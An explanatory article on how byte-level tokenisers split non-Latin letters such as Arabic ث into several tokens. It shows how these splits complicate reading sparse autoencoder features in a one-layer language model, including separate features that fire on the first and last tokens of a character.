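# How splitting non-Latin characters into several tokens affects the interpretation of language model features

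## Characters, bytes, tokens and features

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser splits the input into these chunks. In many models the chunks are sequences of bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text, and they can start or end partway through a character. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and most Chinese characters three. The tokeniser can therefore split a non-Latin letter into two tokens, neither of which is a complete letter.

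Splitting a character into several tokens causes trouble for researchers who study the inside of language models. Much of their work consists of looking for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They usually judge a feature by the tokens on which it is active. If a letter occupies two tokens and the feature responds at only one of them, the feature seems to miss half the letters it is supposed to detect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports this effect in a very small language model for the Arabic letter ث (pronounced like the "th" in "think"). The example below uses the same letter.

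### From a letter to its bytes

A computer represents ث as a number. The Unicode Standard, which covers most of the world's writing systems, sets aside the integers from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (base 16) for characters. Each of these 1,114,112 integers is called a code point. The code point of ث is 062B, or 1,579 in decimal, and is written U+062B. The letter changes shape with its place in a word, but its code point stays the same because the software that draws the text picks the shape.

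From here on, "character" means one Unicode code point. What looks like one letter on screen may be two characters in the file. For example, a file can store ö as one code point or as o followed by a combining diaeresis, and the Unicode Consortium treats the two as equivalent.

UTF-8 is the standard way of turning code points into bytes. About 98.5% of websites used it in 2025, according to figures cited in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) sets out the encoding rules, which give small code points fewer bytes than large ones. In the patterns below, each x stands for one binary digit of the code point.

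| Code points | Bytes | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx | a → 61 |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | ث → D8 AB |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 日 → E6 97 A5 |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | U+233B4, a rare Chinese character → F0 A3 8E B4 |

The code point of ث is 1,579, or 11000101011 in binary, which has eleven digits. It falls in the second row, where the two-byte pattern has eleven free slots. The last six digits, 101011, go into the second byte, and the other five, 11000, go into the first byte.

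```
code point   11000    101011
pattern      110xxxxx 10xxxxxx
filled in    11011000 10101011
hexadecimal  D8       AB
```

The letter "a" needs only one byte. Its code point is U+0061, or 1100001 in binary, and those seven digits fill the seven slots of the first row to give the byte 61.

A byte that starts with 110, 1110 or 11110 is a lead byte, which begins a character and indicates how many bytes the character has. A byte that starts with 10 is a continuation byte. Software that starts reading in the middle of a file can therefore find the nearest character boundary without going back to the beginning.

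Neither a lead byte nor a continuation byte is a character, and the Unicode Consortium states that no byte from 80 to FF can represent one by itself. In ث (D8 AB), the lead byte D8 fixes the top five binary digits of the code point, which leaves 64 possibilities, U+0600 to U+063F. That range includes a good part of the Arabic alphabet. The continuation byte AB fixes only the last six digits. It also ends the Cyrillic letter Ы (D0 AB) and the quotation mark « (C2 AB), so by itself it does not even identify the script.

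### From bytes to tokens

Most current tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE began as a compression algorithm, which Gage named in 1994. Sennrich and co-workers brought it to machine translation in 2016, and OpenAI's GPT-2 used a version that works on raw bytes. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) recounts this history.

*Pruned BPE* (2026) gives the byte-level procedure in its standard form. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values. The algorithm goes through a training corpus, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, takes the most frequent pair and merges it into a new token wherever it occurs. Then it counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that the designers chose in advance, so the number of merges is

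$$N_{\text{merges}} = N_{\text{vocabulary}} - 256 - N_{\text{reserved}},$$

where the reserved tokens are special markers that do not come from merging.

A tiny corpus is enough to see the consequences. *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023) uses the three words "picked pickled pickles". Suppose a fourth word follows them, consisting only of the letter ث, and suppose the vocabulary may hold 261 tokens with none reserved, which allows five merges. Leaving the spaces aside and merging only within words:

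| Merge | Pair | Count | Corpus afterwards | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | p·i·c·k·e·d, p·i·c·k·l·e·d, p·i·c·k·l·e·s, D8·AB | 22 |
| 1 | p + i | 3 | pi·c·k·e·d, pi·c·k·l·e·d, pi·c·k·l·e·s, D8·AB | 19 |
| 2 | c + k | 3 | pi·ck·e·d, pi·ck·l·e·d, pi·ck·l·e·s, D8·AB | 16 |
| 3 | pi + ck | 3 | pick·e·d, pick·l·e·d, pick·l·e·s, D8·AB | 13 |
| 4 | e + d | 2 | pick·ed, pick·l·ed, pick·l·e·s, D8·AB | 11 |
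| 5 | pick + l | 2 | pick·ed, pickl·ed, pickl·e·s, D8·AB | 9 |

Several pairs tie at steps 1, 2 and 4, and breaking the ties differently would change the merge order. After five merges, the four letters of "pick" form one token, while the single letter ث still takes two. This happened because the pair D8 AB occurred only once, other pairs occurred more often, and the merge limit was reached, not because of anything specific to Arabic. If the corpus had contained ث four times, D8 AB would have been the first merge.

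Because the algorithm counts pairs, rare letters are at a disadvantage even in a corpus with plenty of Arabic. The byte D8 is common there, since it opens 64 code points. But D8 followed by AB occurs only where someone has written ث, so other letters don't add to that pair's count. *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Model with Byte-level Subwords* (2021) reports that in a full-sized vocabulary, the bytes of most characters merged back into one token, while those of rare characters remained split across several.

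To tokenise new text, the program replays the recorded merges in the order it learned them. With the toy vocabulary, "pickle" becomes pickl·e. The Japanese and Chinese character 日 never appeared in the corpus, so it becomes three single-byte tokens. A vocabulary built from whole characters needs thousands of starting entries for decent coverage and will still lack some characters. A byte vocabulary can represent any character with only 256 starting entries, as Firestone and colleagues point out, but some of its tokens are not readable text.

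A tokeniser of this kind is called a byte-level tokeniser. A character whose bytes lie in two or more tokens is a split character; its first token holds its first byte and its last token holds its final byte. "First" and "last" refer to the order in which the computer stores the text, not to left and right on the screen, where Arabic runs from right to left. A token that contains an incomplete character is a partial token. The letter "a" can never be a split character because it is a single byte, the smallest piece a byte-level tokeniser can produce. Whether ث is split depends on the tokeniser's merges; the tokeniser of Anthropic's 2023 model split it into two tokens, D8 and AB.

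### From tokens to features

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers then update. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has a single layer, made up of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with 512 neurons. The attention block adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, and the MLP then processes each position separately. A text of a hundred tokens therefore produces a hundred lists of 512 neuron activations, and a ث split into two tokens accounts for two of those lists.

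Single neurons are poor units of study. One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. On that view, the unit to study is a direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations, where each neuron is one axis.

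The tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of ingredients. Let x be the vector of neuron activations at one token. The encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\right)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

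The matrix W_e has one row per feature, and the vectors b_d and b_e are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The i-th entry of f is the activation of feature i at that token. The i-th column of W_d, a vector d_i of length one, is the feature's direction. Suppose a feature's row of W_e gives 3.2 at one token and 0.4 at the next, and its entry in b_e is −1. Its activation is then 2.2 at the first token. At the second, the sum is −0.6, so ReLU sets the activation to zero and the feature is off.

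Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1 ,$$

in which X is the set of training vectors. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total amount of feature activity, with λ setting the exchange rate, so the SAE does best when only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons.

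The SAE was trained on activation vectors from 40 million stretches of text, with 250 tokens sampled from each and all the vectors shuffled together. It processes one vector at a time, without its neighbours. The vectors for D8 and AB, the two halves of a letter, are therefore unrelated examples, and the sample may well include one without the other. Because the SAE cannot join the halves itself, any information about the first token in the second vector comes from the model's attention block.

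Knowing when a feature is active is only half of understanding it. An SAE learns from activations alone, so it could in principle pick up a regularity in the text that the model makes no use of. To rule that out, one has to look at what the feature does to the model's output, which is a prediction of the next token. The model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A feature's logit weights estimate how much it adds to each score when it is active:

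$$\mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}} .$$

To calculate a feature's logit weights, Bricken and colleagues pass its direction through the MLP's output weights (W_down), then an approximation of the model's normalisation step (π subtracts the mean, L rescales), then the matrix that produces the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they shift each feature's logit weights so that their median is zero. A positive weight then means that the feature makes a token more likely relative to the median.

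A feature has one logit weight for each vocabulary entry, so D8 and AB, the two bytes that encode ث in UTF-8, each have their own weight. If ث is not a vocabulary entry, it has no logit weight.

Logit weights are an approximation and can exaggerate a feature's importance. The feature's activations may be too small to matter, it may be active only where other features already make the tokens it promotes very unlikely, or the linear approximation of normalisation may be poor. Logit weights are less reliable in models with more layers, because later layers process the feature's output before it reaches the logits.

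Ablation is a more direct test. The experimenter runs the model on a text up to the MLP, computes the feature's activation at each token j, and removes its contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}^j \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{x}^j - f_i(\mathbf{x}^j)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The experimenter sets the feature to zero and leaves everything else in place, including the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the experimenter records how the log-likelihood of each token in the text changes. If the model gives a lower probability to the actual next token, the feature was helping to predict it.

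A feature active at one token changes the model's prediction of the next token. When ث is split into the tokens D8 and AB, both tokens belong to the same letter, so a feature active at D8 can change the probability the model assigns to AB.

In all these measurements, the index j counts tokens. A feature has an activation at each token, a logit weight for each vocabulary entry and an ablation effect on each predicted token, but the method measures nothing per character. This rarely causes problems in English, because a token such as "pick" holds several whole letters and a reader can see what the activation refers to. When ث is split into the byte tokens D8 and AB, however, a feature has two activations for one letter, and the method has no rule for combining them. If the activation is 0 on D8 and 5 on AB, it is unclear whether the feature has detected the letter or missed half of it.

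## Which characters are split, and where the cuts fall

How often a letter ends up with two activations depends on the tokeniser, and so does the shape of the pieces. Firestone and colleagues give an example in which a single Sanskrit word shows most of the possibilities. They tokenise अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni", the opening of the *Rigveda*) with cl100k_base, the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4. The word has nine characters of three bytes each and becomes twelve tokens:

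| Token | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E0 A4 | start of अ |
| 2 | 85 | end of अ |
| 3 | E0 A4 | start of ग |
| 4 | 97 | end of ग |
| 5 | E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | all of ् and the start of न |
| 6 | A8 | end of न |
| 7 | E0 A4 BF E0 A4 | all of ि and the start of म |
| 8 | AE | end of म |
| 9 | E0 A5 80 | all of ी |
| 10 | E0 A4 | start of ळ |
| 11 | B3 | end of ळ |
| 12 | E0 A5 87 | all of े |

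The first letter, अ (E0 A4 85), takes two tokens, and the final vowel sign, े (E0 A5 87), takes one. The fifth token contains all of ्, a sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel, plus the first two bytes of the next letter, न. The last byte of न, A8, is a token by itself.

Only one possibility is missing from this word, a character that stays as single bytes. Adding it gives four cases, with slashes marking the cuts:

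| Case | Example | Bytes and cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The character is one token | Cyrillic Г in Alibaba's Qwen3 | D0 93 |
| A shared prefix, then a distinguishing suffix | Devanagari अ in cl100k_base | E0 A4 / 85 |
| Single bytes | ꙮ, an "o" from one 15th-century manuscript, in Google's Gemma 3 | EA / 99 / AE |
| A token holds a whole character and part of the next | ् and न in cl100k_base | E0 A5 8D E0 A4 / A8 |

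The same character can be split differently in different contexts. In the Sanskrit word, म and ळ both follow a vowel sign and both start with the bytes E0 A4. For म, those two bytes are merged with the vowel sign, while for ळ they are a separate token. An analyst therefore has to tokenise the actual text, because a list of characters the tokeniser splits would be wrong for some contexts.

### Shared prefixes and single bytes

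*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) points out that a three-byte character needs two merges to become one token, and that the first merge produces a partial character. As with D8 and AB in Arabic, a tokenizer learns the shared first bytes more easily than the complete letter. Most Devanagari letters start with E0 A4 and add to the count for that pair, but only अ adds to the count for E0 A4 + 85. If the vocabulary fills up between the two merges, the letter stays split into two tokens.

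If the vocabulary fills up before either merge, the character stays as three single bytes. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* reports this for short words in Ol Chiki (used for Santali, a language of India) and Tifinagh (used for Berber languages), because a byte-level tokeniser with 64,000 entries had learned virtually no merges for either script. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports the same problem in a released model, Mistral-Nemo, whose tokeniser, Tekken, contains no tokens for the script of Odia, another Indian language. A 37-character Odia sentence takes 99 tokens. Shravan is promoting a competing tokeniser, but anyone can check the claim about missing tokens against Tekken's published vocabulary.

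Some prefixes are much more informative than others. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, give the example of the Chinese characters for "suffer" and "dig". Both begin with the token E6 8C in GPT-4's vocabulary, and both contain the component that means "hand". Unicode orders most Chinese characters by such components, so a shared prefix can hint at meaning. The Arabic lead byte D8 is much less informative, because 63% of the 36,337 Arabic words in their sample start with it.

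### Tokens that cross a character boundary

That 63% is also why one of the most common crossing tokens exists. GPT-style tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. In Arabic text, a space (byte 20) is very often followed by D8, the first byte of many letters, so the pair 20 + D8 has a high count and is merged early. Haslett and Cai find the resulting token, 20 D8, in GPT-4's vocabulary. It joins a complete character, the space, to the first byte of a letter, whose second byte has to start a new token.

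Some crossing tokens are intermediate steps toward tokens made of whole characters. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a vocabulary with the token D0 BE D0, the Cyrillic letter о plus the lead byte of another letter. One further merge completes the second letter and gives ов (D0 BE D0 B2), од (D0 BE D0 B4) or он (D0 BE D0 BD). The partial token stays in the vocabulary and appears whenever о precedes a letter that has no such merge.

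Most of a Thai tokeniser's vocabulary can consist of tokens that mix full and partial characters. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, trained separate 64,000-entry tokenisers for twelve languages. With the pre-splitting pattern from o200k_base, GPT-4o's vocabulary, the Thai tokeniser had 42,831 such tokens, about two thirds of its entries. They trace this to a few early merges between common characters and the two bytes E0 B8.

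The vowel sign า (E0 B8 B2) can illustrate how such a chain runs:

1. E0 and B8 merge, because they open 64 code points that include all the Thai consonants.
2. E0 B8 and B2 merge, which completes า.
3. า and E0 B8 merge into E0 B8 B2 E0 B8. This pair is frequent because its count covers every consonant that follows า.
4. Suppose the next letter is น (E0 B8 99) and the merge that would complete it has not happened yet. Its first two bytes now belong to the token before, so 99 is stranded.
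5. The byte 99 can only merge with whatever comes next, which is often another E0 B8. The new token, 99 E0 B8, begins and ends in the middle of a character.

Each wrong cut moves the next one, and the merges that follow build on the misaligned pieces.

Thai is an outlier, though. The mean over the twelve languages was 5,193 mixed tokens. Without Thai, it is about 1,770, which is still a fair number but far less than two thirds of a vocabulary.

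A feature's activations are harder to interpret on a crossing token than on a plain split. When अ is split into E0 A4 / 85, activations on both tokens at least belong to अ. An activation on the token E0 A5 8D E0 A4 could be a response to the complete sign ्, the beginning of न, or both.

### Training data, vocabulary size and pre-splitting

The text used to train the tokeniser matters most. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained dozens of tokenisers with about 128,000 entries each and measured what share of multi-byte characters each one splits. The test text was FLORES+, a collection of translated sentences, in 31 languages. These six tokenisers use byte-pair encoding and GPT-4o's pre-splitting pattern, and differ in their training text:

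| Training text | Multi-byte characters split |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.7% |
| English and 5 other languages | 26.8% |
| Half English, half code | 24.3% |
| English and 20 other languages | 20.5% |
| English and 30 other languages | 3.1% |
| English and 30 other languages, equally weighted | 1.5% |

Adding the ten languages with the least text to the tokeniser's training data reduces the share of multi-byte characters it splits in this test from 20.5% to 3.1%. A tokeniser trained on twenty-one languages can reasonably be called multilingual, but it still splits a fifth of these characters. Whether it splits a character depends on whether it was trained on that character's script.

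The effect of vocabulary size is harder to isolate, because Meister kept size constant and OpenAI changed it together with the training data. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, GPT-4's had 100,256 and GPT-4o's has 199,998. Haslett and Cai give the example of the Arabic word for "corn", which has three letters. GPT-4 uses four tokens for it, so at least one letter must be split, while GPT-4o uses two, which doesn't require splitting a letter. More generally, they found that GPT-4's tokens carried little information about word meaning in languages with non-Latin scripts, and that GPT-4o's carried more.

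A large vocabulary alone doesn't prevent splitting. Meister also measured the tokenisers of two well-known models. Meta's Llama 3, with 128,256 entries, splits 13.7% of multi-byte characters in the test text, while Mistral-Nemo, with 131,072, splits 0.8%. These averages don't cover scripts outside the 31 languages, such as Odia, where Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser splits every letter.

Land and Bartolo (2024) note in *Fishing for Magikarp* that Qwen and Llama 3 both extended GPT-4's cl100k vocabulary instead of starting afresh, so they probably inherited many of its partial tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that OpenAI released in 2025, uses the newer o200k_base. Shravan reports that GPT-OSS-120B uses 6.79 tokens per Odia word, compared with 16.78 for Llama 3.1.

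Before any merging, pre-splitting uses a fixed pattern to cut the text into chunks, usually at spaces, digits and punctuation. No merge can cross a chunk boundary. In Meister's experiments, the choice of pattern had little effect on the split rate. With the 30-language mixture, the rate was 2.6% with GPT-2's pattern, 3.1% with GPT-4o's and 3.6% with chunking at whitespace alone.

The pattern matters more for some scripts. Land and Arnett found that the cl100k pattern cuts Thai, Hindi and Punjabi words at diacritic marks, such as vowel signs. These cuts explain the odd tokens in the Sanskrit word. The pattern starts a new chunk at the sign ् and puts the following letter न in the same chunk, so ् can merge with the start of न but never with ग, the letter it modifies. The o200k pattern keeps such words together.

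The effect is visible in the number of tokens per character. Land and Arnett measured it for a multilingual tokeniser with 256,000 merges, trained once with each pattern:

| Language | Bytes per character | Tokens per character, cl100k pattern | Tokens per character, o200k pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Thai | 2.68 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Punjabi | 2.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Hindi | 2.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
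| Korean | 2.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 1.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Arabic | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| English | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Thai and Hindi gain a lot from the newer o200k pattern, but its longer chunks also leave more room for crossing merges. With the cl100k pattern, the twelve single-language tokenisers together had only about 20,100 mixed tokens, less than half as many as the Thai tokeniser alone had with o200k.

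Arabic letters can be split even when the average is 0.30 tokens per character. If most common words are single tokens, the average stays well below one even if every rare letter is split into several tokens. Meister's split rate measures splitting directly.

### Byte-level and byte-fallback tokenisers

Nearly all the examples so far come from byte-level tokenisers, which can merge any adjacent bytes. In byte-fallback tokenisers, by contrast, every token must be valid UTF-8, except for up to 256 single-byte tokens, one for each byte value. The tokeniser uses these single-byte tokens only for characters missing from its vocabulary.

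Gemma 3 has a tokeniser of this kind. Firestone and colleagues show how it handles the Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed", which contains ꙮ. The tokeniser keeps each ordinary Cyrillic letter whole, and puts four of them in a single token, but it splits ꙮ into three byte tokens, EA, 99 and AE.

This rule removes two of the four cases. E0 A4 and E0 A5 8D E0 A4 can't be tokens because neither is valid UTF-8. In a byte-fallback model, a three-byte character is either inside one token or split into exactly three. No token mixes part of one character with bytes from another, but a split character may now have three activations instead of two.

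The table's classifications of the main model families come from Firestone and colleagues. The entries for Mistral-Nemo and Exaone come from *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024), and those for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 come from Shravan.

| Byte-level | Byte-fallback |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models since GPT-2, including GPT-OSS-120B | |
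| Llama 3 | Llama 1 and 2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Mistral's earlier models, Mixtral |
| Phi-1, 1.5, 2 and 4 | Phi-3 |
| Qwen, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | Gemma 1, 2 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 1 and 2, Command R, Exaone 3.0 | |

A model's family name is not a reliable guide to its type of tokenizer. Meta switched types with Llama 3, replacing a vocabulary made with the SentencePiece library with one derived from OpenAI's. Microsoft's Phi-3 uses Llama 2's vocabulary, while the other Phi models use byte-level tokenizers. Mistral also switched types.

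The classification includes no models from after 2025, and closed models are harder to classify. For Claude, Meister had to reconstruct the pre-splitting pattern from token counts returned by Anthropic's API, and calls the result an approximation. Meister's 2026 measurements cover only two tokenisers of well-known models, both from 2024. How the flagship models of 2026 split characters is an open question.

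### Partial tokens in the vocabulary

Jang and colleagues counted the partial tokens in five byte-level vocabularies. They also counted the legal pairs, which are two partial tokens that complete each other and that the tokeniser produces when it encodes the combined text.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Partial tokens | Legal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1,224 | 71,000 |
| Exaone 3.0 | 102,000 | 1,222 | 36,000 |
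| Qwen2.5 | 151,000 | 1,320 | 39,000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,000 | 1,307 | 135,000 |
| Command R | 255,000 | 2,956 | 1,479,000 |

To find the pairs, they count the bytes each token lacks or has to spare. The token E0 A4 needs one more continuation byte. The token 9F E8 83 BD starts with one spare continuation byte, followed by the complete Chinese character 能. Together they form ट能, a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character. Few people would ever write that, and models often fail to repeat such strings.

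Partial tokens make up about 1% of each vocabulary, but that share is a poor guide to how often split characters occur in text. Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo have nearly the same number of partial tokens, yet Llama 3's tokeniser split about seventeen times as many multi-byte characters in Meister's test. A few common prefixes can account for most of the splitting, while hundreds of other partial tokens rarely occur.

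Land and Arnett count 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that mix full and partial characters, such as the byte 95 followed by two line breaks. This total would not include a plain prefix such as E0 A4, so it isn't comparable with the numbers from Jang and colleagues.

Many of the rarely used partial tokens are left over from merges, because byte-pair encoding keeps both parts of a merge in the vocabulary after joining them. GPT-2, for example, has a token for "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan", which also has its own token. Land and Bartolo explain that the same thing happens with bytes. When a three-byte character gets its own token, its two-byte prefix stays in the vocabulary, and if the other characters with that prefix also have their own tokens, the prefix is almost never needed.

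A model may see a partial token so rarely in training that it learns almost nothing about it. Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens by flagging candidates from the model's weights, then checking them by prompting the model to repeat the token. They left partial tokens out of the prompting step because they cannot be written as text in a prompt. The evidence that many partial tokens are under-trained therefore comes only from the weights.

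In the output matrix, the vectors of untrained tokens tend to point in a similar direction, because training pushes them all away from the model's typical output. A feature's direction can line up with that shared direction by chance. Its logit weights would then seem to show it promoting or suppressing many partial tokens at once, and it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the feature is specific to a particular script. Nobody has shown this happening for a specific feature, but the possibility is a good reason to check how often a token occurs before interpreting its logit weight.

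### Merging that respects characters

Land and Arnett propose constrained merging, which prevents crossing tokens from forming by adding one condition to the usual algorithm. Two tokens may merge only if both consist of complete characters, or if the merge joins bytes within a single character from left to right.

Under this rule, 20 + D8 cannot merge, because a space is a complete character and D8 is not. D0 BE + D0 and step 3 of the Thai chain fail for the same reason. E0 + A4 and E0 A4 + 85 are still allowed. Rare letters can still be split, but each partial token now contains bytes from only one character.

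They tested the rule on ordinary bytes and on SCRIPT, their own replacement for UTF-8. SCRIPT starts each character as two tokens, one for its block, such as Arabic letters and marks, and one for its position in that block. A single merge then joins the two tokens into the whole character. The letter ث would start as "Arabic letters and marks" plus an index, so its first token would identify the script, which its first UTF-8 byte, D8, does only loosely.

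The figures below are means over the twelve single-language tokenisers, without and with the constraint:

| Encoding and pre-splitting | Tokens per character | Tokens mixing full and partial characters |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes, cl100k pattern | 0.333 → 0.332 | 1,678 → 209 |
| Bytes, o200k pattern | 0.282 → 0.280 | 5,193 → 183 |
| SCRIPT, rule-based | 0.293 → 0.289 | 6,048 → 0 |
| SCRIPT, o200k pattern | 0.284 → 0.280 | 8,062 → 0 |

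Forbidding frequent merges made compression very slightly better in all four rows, though one might expect it to make compression worse. Land and Arnett write that the constraint eliminates partial tokens, but their table still has about 200 for ordinary bytes. The rule permits the prefixes that three- and four-byte characters need in order to merge into one token, and these are probably the partial tokens that remain.

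*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* instead stores many non-Latin characters in UTF-16, where the first 65,536 code points take two bytes each. One merge is then enough to make such a character a single token, as in SCRIPT. On a 24-character fragment of Ol Chiki, this reduced the count from 63 tokens to 39. Some characters remain split, since there are still more tokens than characters.

Land and Arnett recommend constrained merging for general use, but they trained only tokenisers, not language models. Meister has since trained and released models of 1.27 billion parameters with SCRIPT-encoded tokenisers. One of these tokenisers splits 0.1% of multi-byte characters, compared with 3.1% for its byte-level counterpart. The models trained with the two tokenisers predict held-out text about equally well, at roughly 0.713 bits per byte, so removing nearly all the splits did not measurably worsen prediction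 at that size. These are research models, and neither Meister nor Land and Arnett name a production model that uses SCRIPT or constrained merging.

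## Different features for the first and last token of a character

In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one feature is active on D8, the first token of ث, and another is active on AB, the last token, but not on D8. Viewed alone, the second feature seems to miss half of the character.

This one-layer model was trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. It has two copies, A and B, which differ only in their random starting weights, and each has several SAEs. Feature names give the model, the SAE and a number, so A/1/3450 is feature 3450 in SAE 1 of model A. A/1 has 4,096 features, and A/0 has 512.

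A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. When a letter takes two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last one, and A/1/3399 fires on the first. For ث, A/1/3399 fires on the token D8 and A/1/3450 fires on the token AB.

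Hebrew has a similar pair of features. A/1/416 responds to Hebrew script, and A/1/1016 responds to the byte D7, which is the first byte of the 64 code points from U+05C0 to U+05FF, including every letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Bricken and colleagues are more cautious about this pair, saying only that A/1/1016 may account for some of the Hebrew tokens that A/1/416 misses.

| Feature | Fires on | Makes more likely |
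|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script, but typically not first tokens | Arabic characters, D8, D9 |
| A/1/3399 | First tokens of Arabic characters | Not discussed in the paper's case study |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew script | Hebrew characters, D7 |
| A/1/1016 | D7 | Bytes that complete Hebrew characters |

Splitting doesn't explain every case where A/1/3450 fails to fire on Arabic script. In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 also failed to fire on five examples of the prefix ال ("al-", Arabic for "the"), and a third feature, A/1/3134, fired there instead. Even so, the activations of A/1/3450 have a correlation of 0.74 with a score for Arabic script computed from the text alone.

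### What can come next

Bricken and colleagues explain the separate features by what the model has to predict next. After D8, the character is incomplete, so the next token has to start with one of the 64 continuation bytes (80 to BF). After AB, the character is complete, so the next token can't start with a continuation byte. It could be another Arabic letter, a space, a full stop, or D8 or D9 as the start of another split letter.

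One feature would have trouble serving both positions. In a one-layer model, feature i changes the logits at token j by roughly

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}^j)\,\mathbf{v}_i ,$$

where the vector v_i contains the feature's logit weights. The activation f_i varies from token to token, but it is never negative, and v_i is fixed. A single Arabic feature active on both halves of ث would therefore promote the same tokens after each half. If it promoted D8 and D9, it would help after AB and do harm after D8, where another lead byte would break the character. Other parts of the model could cancel the harm, but with two features there is nothing to cancel.

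The logit weights of A/1/3450 fit this account. Most are close to zero, but a small separate group has high values for Arabic characters and for tokens that help encode them, especially D8 and D9. The encoding of every code point from U+0600 to U+067F, which covers the basic Arabic alphabet, starts with one of these two bytes. The feature thus promotes two tokens on which it typically doesn't fire. This makes sense if the feature is active at the end of a letter and helps predict the start of the next, but it would be strange if the feature merely marked Arabic text.

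The Hebrew pair shows both halves of the pattern, because Bricken and colleagues also report that A/1/1016 predicts the bytes that complete a Hebrew character. They describe only where A/1/3399 fires and leave its logit weights to their online feature browser.

Another feature, A/1/2937, shows the same forward-looking behaviour without any split characters. It fires on DNA sequences such as TCT, but also on the characters '- in 5'-TCT, which usually come just before DNA. Setting the feature to zero on those characters makes the model worse at predicting the sequence that follows.

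### Cycles in Tamil and Chinese

In a run of split characters, first and last tokens alternate, and so do the features that fire on them. Bricken and colleagues compare this to a finite state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each new symbol. In a simple example from A/0, one feature fires on the capitals in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, and another fires on the underscores. Each feature makes the tokens that the other fires on more likely.

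Tamil works the same way. Its Unicode block, U+0B80 to U+0BFF, has 128 code points. The first 64 begin with the bytes E0 AE and the other 64 with E0 AF, so the first token identifies the script and which half of the block the character is in, and the last token identifies the character within that half. For example, the model's tokeniser splits ண (U+0BA3) into E0 AE and A3.

The word கண் ("eye") has three characters, க, ண and the vowel-cancelling sign ். If the tokeniser splits all three in this way, the cycle runs as follows:

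| Token | Position | Active feature | Tokens it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 AE | start of க | first-token feature | continuation bytes, such as 95 |
| 95 | end of க | last-token feature | E0 AE and E0 AF |
| E0 AE | start of ண | first-token feature | continuation bytes, such as A3 |
| A3 | end of ண | last-token feature | E0 AE and E0 AF |
| E0 AF | start of ் | first-token feature | continuation bytes, such as 8D |
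| 8D | end of ் | last-token feature | E0 AE and E0 AF |

The first-token feature affects the last-token feature only indirectly. It makes token 95 more likely to come next, and if 95 does come next, that token activates the last-token feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that the model never learned the pair as a unit. The alternation comes from the text the model learned to predict.

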